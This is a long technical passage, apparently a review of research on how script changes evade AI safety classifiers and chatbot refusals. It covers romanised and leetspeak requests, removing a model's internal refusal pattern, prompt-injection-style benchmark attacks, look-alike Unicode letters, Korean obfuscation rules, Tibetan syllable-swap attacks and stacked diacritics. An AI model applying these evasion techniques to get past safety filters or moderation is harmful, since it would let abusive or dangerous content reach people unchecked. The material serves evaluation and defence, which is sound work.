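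Some of the remaining failures may need safety training on altered text. Refusals in chatbots depend partly on a particular pattern of internal activity, and removing that pattern makes many models comply. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the pattern found with Arabic script ended all 17 Arabizi refusals tested. Removing the English pattern ended only 12 of 41 leetspeak refusals, although the model read leetspeak well. Bin Safi infers that refusals of well-understood altered text can depend on something other than the usual pattern, and that training across scripts would help in those cases. Larger models read altered text better, so this kind of failure may be more common in them.

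### When failing to understand looks like safety

A chatbot that misunderstands a harmful request is unlikely to give useful help, so it can seem safer than it is. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, found that in many cases attacks succeeded no more often than in English. But chatbots also refused less often, and many more of their responses neither refused nor helped.

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in Bangla by asking five models to explain 53 insults. In each prompt, a student says someone called him one of the insults and asks what it means. Annotators recorded whether the explanation was correct and whether the answer repeated the insult.

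| Form of the insult | Explained correctly | Repeated in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Romanised Bangla | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Bangla with spaces between characters | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| English equivalent | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| English with spaces between characters | 87.5% | 45.3% |

Inserting spaces into the Bangla insults made the models repeat them less often. Habib and colleagues count less repetition as better containment of offensive language, but they call this improvement a mirage because the spaces split the words into tokens that the models could not interpret. For one insult, correct explanations fell to 20% and no model repeated the word.

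The English results show that this can't be the whole explanation. With spaces inserted, the models repeated the insult in 45.3% of answers but explained it correctly in 87.5%, so at least 42% of the answers explained the word without repeating it.

Repetition is also a poor measure of safety in this test, since repeating an insult to explain it to the person who received it does little harm. The fall in correct explanations is more useful, though it varied by model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained 42 of the 53 insults correctly in Bangla script and 51 in Latin letters, so a tester shouldn't assume that a model reads native script best.

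### Why IndicJR's lower attack success is hard to interpret

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), the test of South Asian languages that Kabir and colleagues cite, covered 12 models in 12 languages. The average attack success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in romanised text and 0.488 when the two were mixed, which seems to show that romanisation makes chatbots much safer.

However, the tasks used in the attacks were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took passages from Wikipedia and added instructions typical of attacks, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The model had to state in a fixed data format whether it would refuse, comply or abstain, and every "comply" counted as a successful attack. The fall to 0.416 therefore means the models agreed to fewer harmless tasks. They may have understood less or refused unnecessarily. When the models could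 reply freely, measured attack success was between 0.93 and 1.00, as expected for harmless tasks.

The treatment of malformed replies adds to the uncertainty, because the stated rules count a reply that breaks the required format as an abstention, and so as a failed attack. A model that garbled its replies because it couldn't follow romanised text would therefore look safer.

The published figures don't quite fit those rules, though. Llama 3.1 405B gave a valid reply to 67.5% of the attacked tasks, but its success rate is 92.2%, perhaps because some of the rates leave out malformed replies. Separate counts of refusals, abstentions and malformed replies for each script would show what changed. Without them, the lower success rate is not evidence that romanised requests are safer.

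### Models that fail more often in English

Poor comprehension doesn't explain every case in which a chatbot seems safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations were most vulnerable in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bangla.

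To check whether Grok had misunderstood the other languages, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of incomprehension in its responses, and it found them in only 2.2%. After they corrected for this, Grok's failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in any of the low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. Grok apparently understood most of the requests in those languages and refused more of them than it did in English.

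The researchers ran the same models at several randomness settings, so the 61 configurations represent fewer than 61 models. The 22 include all four DeepSeek configurations, which failed on only about 3% of requests overall, so a few requests could determine which language came out worst. The pattern recurred on a second set of requests, in 22 of 53 configurations, though partly in different models.

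Zhang and colleagues compared languages, not scripts, so their results don't predict the effect of romanisation. But the results show that English is an unreliable baseline for measuring that effect.

### A danger signal below the threshold

A model may also detect that a request is harmful without reacting strongly enough to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three 2024 models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Korean, and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Burmese and Amharic.

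Aziz and colleagues took the list of numbers *h* that a model computes for a request partway through its processing. They averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless requests in the high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *v*, and any new request *x* then receives a harmfulness score:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the model usually refused.

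The researchers then built a small classifier from such scores and set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. They used the classifier to strengthen or weaken the signal inside the model. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%.

This is good evidence that some information about harm is preserved when the language changes. It doesn't show that the models fully understood the requests, since a few familiar words could raise the score. Aziz and colleagues also counted refusals but didn't separate harmful answers from off-topic ones, so some of the apparent safety failures may have been the kind of misreading that Bin Safi found.

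### Four outcomes and what to do about them

A tester can distinguish these problems by testing comprehension and safety on the same unsafe messages. The model should handle these messages correctly in native script, and native speakers should be able to read the altered versions. The comprehension test can follow Bin Safi's design, with the answer options in another language and the correct option placed in each position in turn. The tester should also run it on the native-script versions to measure how well the model does when reading is not a problem.

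Each message then has one of four outcomes. The table includes counts calculated from Bin Safi's percentages for five models, covering 600 pairings of a model with an altered request. A request counts as understood if the model chose the correct meaning in at least three of the four positions, and as caught if the model refused it.

| Outcome | Count | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
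| Understood and caught | 79 | Safety training works on this form | No repair, but check harmless messages in the same form |
| Understood but missed | 361 | The model doesn't use the meaning it can recover, or its safety training doesn't cover this form | Convert the text first; if the model still misses it, add safe and unsafe training examples or adjust the threshold |
| Not understood but caught | 13 | The model reacts to one familiar word or to the script itself | Measure false alarms on harmless messages before counting this as a success |
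| Not understood and missed | 147 | The model can't read this form | Use a separate conversion program, or train on ordinary text in this form |

The second row needs a further check. The tester should give the model two native-script versions of the message, one written by a native speaker and one converted by the model. If the model catches both, conversion is a promising repair. If it catches only the native speaker's version, its own conversion is too inaccurate, and a better conversion program may help. Since the test began with messages that the model catches in native script, a miss on the native speaker's version would suggest that the model's labels are unstable.

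In Bin Safi's data, the models refused 18% of the requests they understood, compared with 8% of those they didn't. Since they still failed to refuse most of the requests they understood, better understanding alone may not restore detection.

### How far this applies to separate classifiers

If a classifier can't interpret a harmful request, it may label the request safe and pass it on to a model that can. Poor comprehension in a chatbot has a different effect, because the chatbot usually can't help with a request it can't interpret.

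Romanising prompts can lower a chatbot's attack success rate while raising a classifier's miss rate. BanglaShield shows both effects in Command A+, the language model whose miss rate rose most. When Kabir and colleagues used it as a chatbot, romanisation cut the share of harmful and severe requests it helped with from 32.0% to 17.8%. The share of suitable answers to prompts that were offensive but deserved a reply also fell, from 71% to 25%, so the model was not simply being more careful.

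A guard model can also handle a language better than a chatbot does. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two chatbots often failed to complete tasks in Farsi because they couldn't run the translated tools. Granite Guardian, a separate guard model with only two billion parameters, flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those seeking sensitive information. Without a false alarm rate on harmless Farsi prompts, though, those figures show little about how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

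Some chatbot failures have no equivalent in a classifier. After Aziz and colleagues applied their repair, the added classifier correctly identified 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B still failed to refuse. With a separate classifier, the operator could have blocked those requests.

Many classifiers output only a label or a score, so a tester can't ask them what a message means, but any scores can still help. If unsafe romanised messages still score higher than safe ones, but all the scores have shifted down, a lower threshold may be enough. If safe and unsafe messages have much the same scores, no threshold will separate them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports something close to this for a small version of Qwen3Guard on implicit hate speech. Depending on the language, a hateful message had only a 54% to 73% chance of outscoring a harmless one, when random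 scoring would give 50%. The model was weakest in romanised Hindi and Arabic.

If a classifier's scores don't separate safe from unsafe messages, both explanations remain possible. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes an English-only guard model's misses to a lack of harmful training examples in other languages, not to an inability to reason in them, but a high miss rate alone is consistent with either. BanglaShield provides somewhat better evidence. Its encoder, MuRIL, had already been trained on pairs of native-script and romanised text, yet the version that Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned only on Bangla script did badly on romanised text. Some general exposure to romanisation was evidently not enough for the model to apply what it had learned from the safety labels to text in Latin letters.

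A developer with access to the encoder could train a copy on a task unrelated to safety, such as sorting messages by topic, using Bangla script, and then test it on romanised messages. If topic sorting fails as badly as safety classification, the problem isn't specific to safety, and the encoder probably needs training on more romanised text of every kind. If topic sorting still works, training the classifier on romanised messages labelled safe or unsafe is the better first step.

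## Testing look-alike letters and rearranged syllables

Instead of romanising a whole message, a writer can change the script of a single letter. In "scоpe", for example, the о is Cyrillic, and most fonts draw it exactly like the Latin letter. Like an inserted character, this substitution can stop a keyword filter from matching the word and break the word into unusual tokens.

### Checking a word for mixed scripts

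The Unicode Consortium defines a check for such words. Each character *c* has a set *S*(*c*) of scripts that use it. Most letters belong to one script, while ordinary digits and most punctuation count as belonging to all of them. The set for a word *w* contains only the scripts that all its characters share:

*R*(*w*) = *S*(*c*₁) ∩ *S*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*c*ₙ)

The word is mixed-script if *R*(*w*) is empty and single-script otherwise. "Scоpe" is mixed-script because its Latin letters and its Cyrillic о have no script in common.

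The check misses words written entirely in look-alike letters. All five letters of "ѕсоре" are Cyrillic, so the word is single-script even though it looks like the English "scope". The check also misses "circ1e", because the digit 1 belongs to every script.

Much ordinary writing also mixes scripts within a word. The Japanese word for an eraser, 消しゴム, uses three. Unicode allows for this by treating Japanese as one writing system that covers all three scripts, and it does the same for Korean, which uses Hangul and Chinese characters. Neither system includes Latin letters, so words that combine them with another script still count as mixed. Koreans attach grammatical endings directly to Latin abbreviations, as in AI가 ("AI" as the subject of a sentence), and Bangla speakers write class-এ ("in class").

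For user names and similar identifiers, Unicode defines a strictness level that allows Latin letters alongside any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek, which share many letter shapes with Latin. An operator could apply the same rule to each word in a message. That would allow class-এ, but it would also allow a Hindi word with one letter swapped for a Latin one.

### Comparing skeletons

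To find look-alikes that the script check misses, Unicode compares the "skeletons" of two strings. For left-to-right text, a program makes a skeleton in four steps:

1. It converts the string to NFD, which takes characters apart.
2. It removes characters that are normally invisible, including joiners.
3. It replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape, taken from a published list.
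4. It converts the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. In "ѕсоре", only the third of the four steps changes anything. It replaces Cyrillic ѕ, с, о, р and е with Latin s, c, o, p and e.

| String | Letters | Script check | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| scope | All Latin | Single-script | scope |
| scоpe | Latin with a Cyrillic о | Mixed-script | scope |
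| ѕсоре | All Cyrillic | Single-script | scope |

A matching skeleton doesn't prove that anyone is evading a filter. The ordinary Russian word сор ("litter") has the skeleton "cop", and Unicode warns that comparing Latin with Cyrillic will flag many legitimate strings. It also warns against using skeletons to normalise text. The list turns the digit 1 into the letter l, so "page 11" would reach the classifier as "page ll".

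Skeletons are more useful for checking a test set. If the ordinary and altered forms of a word have the same skeleton, the substitution counts as a look-alike under Unicode's list. The tester should also report how many altered words are mixed-script, because an operator could find those with a simple rule.

### Masked tweets in English

The best evidence on look-alike letters in actual use comes from English. Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, took 41 offensive words, replaced letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and searched Twitter for the altered spellings. They found 90,788 tweets posted between 2009 and 2022. Although the search terms used only Cyrillic substitutes, the tweets contained 1,281 different non-Latin characters, not counting emoji.

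Two annotators labelled a random sample of 700 tweets and judged 40% of them hateful. Cooper and colleagues then ran seven hate speech detectors on the sample, first as posted and then with every look-alike replaced by the Latin letter it imitated. They made some of the replacements by hand because no existing tool covered all the characters. The F1 scores below are theirs, and the miss and false alarm rates are calculated from their published precision and recall. All seven detectors are from 2023 or earlier, so the results are historical.

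| Detector | F1, masked | F1, restored | Miss rate, masked | Miss rate, restored | False alarms, masked | False alarms, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 98% | 52% | 1% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 84% | 22% | 11% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 83% | 37% | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 54% | 2% | 36% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 60% | 34% | 30% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 43% | 17% | 43% | 39% |
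| 7 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 56% | 16% | 25% | 36% |

Restoring the letters lowered every detector's miss rate, but it raised the false alarm rate of six of the seven. Detector 4 then flagged almost everything, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 53% even though its F1 score rose. Because 98% of the sample was offensive, most of the false alarms must be rude tweets that the annotators didn't consider hateful. They therefore reveal little about how the detectors treat harmless posts.

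Twitter's software identified 60.5% of the sample as Czech and only 21% as English, although the annotators found that 92% was English. Look-alikes could therefore cause a system that chooses a classifier by language to choose the wrong one.

### Restoring the letters with a language model

A fixed list of look-alikes goes out of date, since new ones appeared in the tweets every year from 2009 to 2022. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) therefore used two 2024 language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to restore the text. In the direct method, the model selected which characters to replace. In the fill-in method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model predicted the missing letters.

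The researchers scored how similar the results were to the correct text, with a maximum score of 1. They used 28,746 ordinary tweets to which they had added look-alikes, and the 700 real masked tweets from the earlier study.

| Method | Tweets with added look-alikes | Real masked tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fill-in | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
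| Llama 3.1 8B, fill-in | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode, a fixed conversion table | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No restoration | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Unicode normalisation did not help, because Cyrillic о and Latin o are not equivalent characters. All the methods that substantially changed the text did worse on real tweets, where Llama fell behind the simple conversion table. The fill-in method is weak on words made entirely of look-alikes, because it replaces every letter with a blank.

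Four hate speech detectors scored between 0.24 and 0.52 on the masked tweets, between 0.56 and 0.69 after GPT-4o-mini restored them directly, and between 0.57 and 0.71 after people restored them. GPT-4o-mini's restorations therefore helped the detectors nearly as much as people's did.

Much of the benefit of training the detectors on masked tweets must have come from learning how the annotators defined hate speech. In 2023, this training raised the best F1 score to 0.88, which the researchers took as evidence that detectors can learn to recognise masked hate speech. In 2025, they trained the four detectors on tweets that people had restored, which contained no look-alikes, and the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.94.

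### Each script needs its own substitutions

The instruction to replace every non-Latin character works in English because ordinary English text contains hardly any. In Hindi, it would replace the whole message. The Cyrillic substitutes are also useless in Hindi because they imitate Latin letters. The table shows some substitutions that suit other scripts.

| Script | Ordinary | Altered | What changed |
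|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | घर ("house") | धर | Another Devanagari letter replaces घ |
| Devanagari | दुःख ("sorrow") | दु:ख | A colon replaces the sign ः |
| Tamil | ஶ்ரீ ("Sri", a title) | ஸ்ரீ | Another Tamil letter comes first, but many devices draw the two words identically |
| Hangul | 귀엽다 ("cute") | 커엽다 | A syllable of similar shape replaces 귀 |
| Hangul | 국밥 ("soup with rice") | 弓밥 | A Chinese character replaces 국 |

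Every altered word in the table passes the mixed-script check. Even 弓밥 passes, because Unicode counts Hangul and Chinese characters together as Korean. Skeletons don't solve the problem either. The Unicode Consortium names the Tamil pair as one its list of look-alikes can't handle, and says the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

Some of these changes are also ordinary habits. Many Hindi speakers type the colon in दु:ख because it is easier to find on the keyboard, so that form belongs in the false alarm test too.

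### Finding similar syllables in Tibetan

A program can find look-alikes by comparing pictures of them, so nobody has to list them by hand. In *TSCheater*, Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024) rendered 18,833 Tibetan syllables as images in one font and scored every pair with an image-matching formula, where 1 means identical. They treated the syllables in any pair that scored between 0.8 and 1 as possible replacements for each other.

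For each syllable in a text, the TSCheater program tries the replacements and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then makes the chosen replacements one by one, starting with those likely to have the most effect, until the label changes. A second version replaces whole words.

Cao and colleagues tested it on eight classifiers, made by fine-tuning four language models on the news-title and sentiment tasks used for HITL-GAT. They compared it with two of their earlier programs. TSAttacker chooses replacement syllables that a model represents as similar in meaning, and TSTricker gets its replacements from a language model.

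| Program | Fall in accuracy | Average letters changed per text | Texts that readers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 16 to 36 points | 5.1 to 8.1 | 167 |
| TSTricker | 29 to 57 points | 4.1 to 17.0 | 49 |
| TSCheater | 28 to 57 points | 1.7 to 10.0 | 377 |

The study does not report the attack's success rate, but the fall in accuracy it reports sets a minimum for it. If accuracy drops by 57 points, the attack must have worked on at least 57% of the texts the classifier had labelled correctly.

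TSTricker caused the largest fall in six of the eight classifiers, although the paper says that TSCheater is more effective than the earlier programs. TSCheater's advantage was with readers, who accepted almost eight times as many of its texts. Part of that advantage came from the limit on edits, which removed heavily altered texts before readers saw them and so favoured a program that changes few letters. The number of texts that each program submitted would show how much the limit contributed.

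TSCheater's replacements are all Tibetan syllables, so a mixed-script check can't detect them. They may also differ in meaning from the syllables they replace. Cao and colleagues argue that syllables that look similar tend to have similar meanings, but their evidence is a similarity score from Tibetan-BERT, one of the models under attack. They expect the method to transfer to Devanagari, where that assumption is risky because words that look alike, such as घर and धर, can have different meanings.

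### Five kinds of disguise in Korean

Korean writers can disguise text in many ways besides swapping look-alike characters. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives 17 rules, grouped into five classes, from disguised reviews on travel and map sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. One example contains the phrase "only Koreans can make out", which suggests that some reviewers were hiding their opinions from foreign hosts and translation software, not from a safety classifier.

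| Class | Ordinary | Disguised | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological | 한국인 여러분 ("fellow Koreans") | 헌쿡인 열어분 | Spellings that sound similar |
| Iconological | 멍멍이 귀엽다 ("the doggy is cute") | 댕댕이 커엽다 | Syllables that look similar |
| Transliteration | 공부 망했어요 ("my studying went badly") | Gongbu mang했어요 | Sounds or words borrowed from another script or language |
| Syntactic | 오랜만에 외국여행 ("a trip abroad after a long time") | 오만랜에 외여국행 | Syllables in a different order, or changed spacing |
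| Pragmatic | 오늘 학교 ("school today") | 오늘 ♡ 《학교》 | Added symbols or emoji |

Lee and colleagues built the KOTOX dataset from 2,294 pairs of sentences, each with one toxic and one neutral sentence. They made three disguised versions of each pair, using two, three and four of the rules respectively. The numbers of pairs in the training, validation and test sets are all multiples of three, which suggests that the three versions of each pair are all in the same set, as they should be.

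They then trained three toxicity classifiers on either ordinary or disguised sentences. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on ordinary text | Trained on ordinary, tested on disguised | Trained and tested on disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 | 65.9 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| XLM-R | 95.1 | 53.7 | 89.6 |

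The RoBERTa classifier lost about 22 points on disguised text, and training on such text recovered 15 of them without lowering its score on ordinary text. XLM-R's larger fall is less reliable because its score of 53.7 varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The paper also gives a standard deviation of almost 48 for the score of 95.1, which is impossible because scores cannot exceed 100.

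HateBERT made errors on 27% of the sentences with phonological changes, 35% of those with syntactic changes and 36% of those with pragmatic changes. This is weak evidence that rearranged syllables are harder to classify than similar sounds, because every sentence combined at least two rules.

Restoring the disguised sentences was much harder for models than for people. Three native speakers restored 500 of them and scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of how many short character sequences match the correct text. GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples, and the best of three smaller models trained on KOTOX scored 40. On 144 real reviews, the trained models scored 22 to 31. The native speakers' score shows that the disguises are readable, at least to people familiar with them. The non-specialist evaluators listed in the study are doctoral students who have used online communities daily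 for at least ten years, so other readers may find the sentences harder.

Restoring text before classifying it can change the text's meaning. Disguised characters remained in only about 1% of one trained model's outputs. Its usual mistake was to write fluent Korean with the wrong content, such as turning 씨푸드 (the English word "seafood" in Hangul) into the Korean for "beef". A classifier would have no way to detect such an error, so a test of restoration should compare the labels before and after, as well as the wording.

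### Does a Latin "r" look like र?

In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (October 2026), Agrahari, Kumar and Singh present a Hindi benchmark for detecting AI-written text. One of its five text alterations replaces letters with look-alikes. In their example, भारत ("India") becomes भाrत, with a Latin r that they describe as visually similar to the Devanagari र.

The two letters represent similar sounds but have different shapes. The r also has no line along the top, so it leaves a gap in the line that joins the rest of the word. Four annotators rated 800 texts from the benchmark for fluency, apparent origin, coherence and accuracy, but nobody rated whether the substituted letters resembled the originals.

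The best version of the researchers' detector was right on 84% to 89% of unaltered texts, depending on the type of writing, and on 80% of texts with substituted letters. Misspellings reduced its accuracy to 52%. The detector translates each text into English and back, then measures how much it has changed. A translator that renders भाrत as "India" would repair the word, so the small fall in accuracy with substituted letters doesn't show that the detector can handle real look-alikes. The detector also classifies texts by who wrote them, not by whether they are safe.

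भाrत is still worth including in a safety test, because someone might write it and a Hindi speaker who knows Latin letters can read it. But it only tests how a classifier handles romanisation inside a word. It doesn't show how the classifier handles substituted letters that readers don't notice, which a writer could use throughout a message without making it look odd.

To check whether substituted letters are true look-alikes, the tester can show native speakers single words, half of them altered, and ask which ones have a wrong letter. If the readers are right only about half the time, they are guessing, and the letters are true look-alikes. If they spot nearly every altered word, the tester should report the results as a test of visible changes.

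## Testing added, repeated and missing marks

A writer can also disguise a word by changing only the marks or dots on its letters. The table shows five such changes. They need separate tests, because some are ordinary spelling and others can turn a word into a different one.

| Alteration | Ordinary | Altered | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional marks added | قلم ("pen") | قَلَم | 3 → 5 | 6 → 10 |
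| One mark repeated | ที่ ("at") | ที่่ | 3 → 4 | 9 → 12 |
| Incompatible marks stacked | قلم | قَُلم | 3 → 5 | 6 → 10 |
| Dots removed | قلم | ٯلم | 3 → 3 | 6 → 6 |
| Mark removed | ที่ | ที ("time", as in "one time") | 3 → 2 | 9 → 6 |

The added vowels in قَلَم are correct Arabic. A second tone mark on ที่ is never correct, but it doesn't change the word. In قَُلم, the first letter has the marks for both a and u, so nobody could pronounce it as written, although a reader can ignore them. Removing marks or dots is more likely to change the word. Removing the tone mark from ที่ leaves ที, another common Thai word, and قلم and فلم ("film") look the same without their dots.

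### Why a repeated mark looks different on different phones

The altered ที่่ is still one grapheme cluster, however many tone marks it has. Its appearance depends on the font, which has rules for placing a mark on a letter and may also have rules for placing one mark above another. If the font has a rule for two tone marks, the second appears above the first. Otherwise, both may be drawn in the same spot, and the word looks normal. Some software draws the extra mark on a dotted circle instead.

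The extra mark in a string can therefore be visible on one phone and invisible on another, so the display check should record which devices showed it.

### What normalisation does to marks

Unicode gives every combining mark a number called its combining class. During normalisation, a program compares each mark *a* with the mark *b* after it and swaps them if

*class*(*a*) > *class*(*b*) > 0

It repeats this until no pair needs swapping, which puts the marks in canonical order. Marks of the same class keep the order the writer typed them in, and a mark of class 0 never moves.

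| Word | Marks as typed | Classes | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ปู่ ("grandfather") | Tone mark, then vowel | 107, 103 | Vowel, then tone mark |
| ที่ ("at") | Tone mark, then vowel | 107, 0 | No change |
| ที่่ | Vowel, then two tone marks | 0, 107, 107 | No change |
| سكَّر ("sugar") | Doubling mark, then vowel | 33, 30 | Vowel, then doubling mark |

It is easy to type a Thai tone mark before the vowel sign instead of after it. Normalisation corrects this mistake in ปู่ but not in ที่, because the two vowel signs have different combining classes. Normalisation also never deletes repeated marks, so a word with fifty tone marks would keep all fifty in each of the four normalisation forms.

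The Arabic row shows a side effect of normalisation. Correctly typed Arabic has the doubling mark, called shadda, before the vowel, and normalisation moves it after the vowel. Both orders look the same to readers, but a classifier can be affected if its developers trained it on text in one order and the operator sends it text in the other.

### How Arabic writers use marks

A tester needs to know which marks are ordinary before treating any as an attempt to evade the classifier. *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) counts the marks in six kinds of Arabic text.

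| Text | Words with a mark | Lines with a mark | Shadda typed before its vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Poetry | 53.8% | 81.2% | 99.9% |
| Novels | 5.6% | 50.8% | 99.4% |
| ChatGPT output | 5.3% | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| United Nations documents | 1.4% | 15.6% | 99.9% |
| News | 1.3% | 13.9% | 59.6% |

Few words in Arabic news carry vowel marks, but a classifier labels whole messages, so a rule that treated any vowel mark as suspicious would flag about one line of news in seven. Most of the marks in news are a single kind, the ending "-an" in words like شكراً ("thank you"). Writers nearly always type this mark before the final letter in novels and children's books, and nearly always after it in news, poetry and UN documents. Normalisation doesn't remove this difference, because it never moves a mark past a letter.

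People also make mistakes with marks when they aren't trying to evade a classifier. Elgamal and colleagues found two short u marks where the writer needed the single mark for "-un", marks at the start of a word with no letter to sit on, and correct marks on the wrong letter. They checked 3,000 marked words by hand and found errors in 2.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% in children's books to 7.0% in the ChatGPT output.

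In news text, about 40% of shadda and vowel combinations were in the reverse order. The cause could be careless typing or software normalising the text, which would produce this order.

The ChatGPT text came from a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked the chatbot to correct the grammar of unmarked Arabic, and it added marks they had not requested. A guard model that screens a chatbot's replies may therefore receive odd marks that no person typed. None of the six kinds of text comes from social media, so an operator should count marks in its own users' messages before deciding what is unusual.

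### Does Unicode's limit on marks suit ordinary messages?

The Unicode Consortium limits marks in one narrow case, the quoted name that can precede an email address, such as "Mina" in "Mina" <mina@example.com>. The name may have at most four consecutive nonspacing marks (combining marks that take up no width of their own), and never the same one twice in a row. An email program can use the limit to flag a suspicious name. The standard that contains the limit covers identifiers, not general text.

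The ban on doubled marks would work fairly well on running text in Thai. It would catch ที่่, and correct Thai never needs the same tone mark twice on a letter. In Arabic it would also catch writers who type two short u marks by mistake, so a doubled mark suggests odd typing but doesn't show that the content is harmful.

The limit of four marks fits less well. A letter in modern Arabic takes at most three marks, so someone could put four incompatible vowels on one letter and stay within the limit. In Biblical Hebrew, a letter can legitimately have four. The letter ש may carry a dot that distinguishes "sh" from "s", another dot inside it, a vowel and a mark for chanting. For running text, the tester would need to set a separate limit for each script, based on ordinary writing.

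Writers can also get around the ban on doubled marks in some scripts. If an Arabic writer types a vowel, a shadda and the same vowel again, normalisation brings the two vowels together and the rule catches them. But normalisation doesn't reorder Thai tone marks, because they all have the same combining class, so a writer can alternate two different tone marks up to the limit of four. In Hindi, the vowel signs ◌ि and ◌ी take up their own width and don't count as nonspacing marks, so the rule would accept हिन्दीी, with the last vowel sign typed twice.

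The same standard describes a more precise approach for domain names, in which the operator lists the sequences where each mark may appear. As with mixed-script words, the tester should report how many of the altered words a simple rule would catch.

### Adding vowels and moving dots in Arabic

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) measured how added vowel marks affect accuracy on a task unrelated to safety. They fine-tuned five encoders on Arabic tweets without vowel marks to label tweets as positive or negative. One program then inserted vowel marks into test tweets, and another replaced letters with similar ones, such as those that differ by a single dot. The table shows each encoder's accuracy.

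| Encoder | Unaltered | Vowel marks added | Similar letters substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% |

Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so AraBERT's 2% accuracy is too low to be explained by the marks simply making the tweets unreadable. The programs made different altered tweets for each encoder, so they probably kept the versions that changed its label. In that case, the figures measure how often someone with many attempts can find a version that the encoder mislabels, not how it would label a tweet with correct vowels.

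MARBERT kept nearly all its accuracy, while XLM-T lost 29 points. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT did well because its original training included varied and untidy tweets, but that can't be the whole explanation, since XLM-T was also trained on Twitter data.

The study used software rather than human readers to judge whether the altered tweets kept their meaning. A safety test should include a version in which a native speaker adds only the correct vowels, without searching for the most damaging ones. That version would show how the classifier handles text from people who write all the vowel marks.

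### Marks that defeat systems reading text as images

Some developers have tried to avoid the problems of code points by having software read the message as an image. Two strings that look the same should then give the same result, whatever invisible characters they contain. In *When Vision Fails*, first posted in 2023, Boucher and colleagues attacked this defence with marks that appear in the image but hardly bother a reader.

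The researchers inserted up to five accents into English or German text. A search program started with 32 random arrangements of accents and improved them over ten rounds, keeping those that damaged the system's output most. It needed no access to the system's internals. The researchers generated 500 altered texts for each number of accents and tested five systems.

| System | Measure | No added marks | Limit of five marks |
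|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, Microsoft's text-reading model | Edit distance from the original text | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR followed by IBM's toxicity classifier | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| TrOCR followed by Facebook's English–French translator | Translation quality (chrF) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| A German–English translator that reads pictures directly | Translation quality (chrF) | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| A question-answering model built on Google's CANINE | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

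Unlike the other models, CANINE reads code points one by one, using neither a tokeniser nor pictures. Its result suggests that doing without a tokeniser is not enough to protect a model from added marks.

The second row is the only test of a safety classifier. Two well-placed marks were enough to reduce its accuracy to below 50%. Like the Arabic figures, this is a worst case that depends on searching for the right positions. All the models tested are from before 2025.

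Boucher and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in the United States and kept 194 responses. Participants retyped marked sentences without the marks, with 93% to 98% accuracy, and judged whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. On the six sentences that the classifier had got wrong, 94% to 99% of participants answered correctly. They did worst on a mild complaint about a band, which 80% of them judged correctly and the classifier had also labelled correctly.

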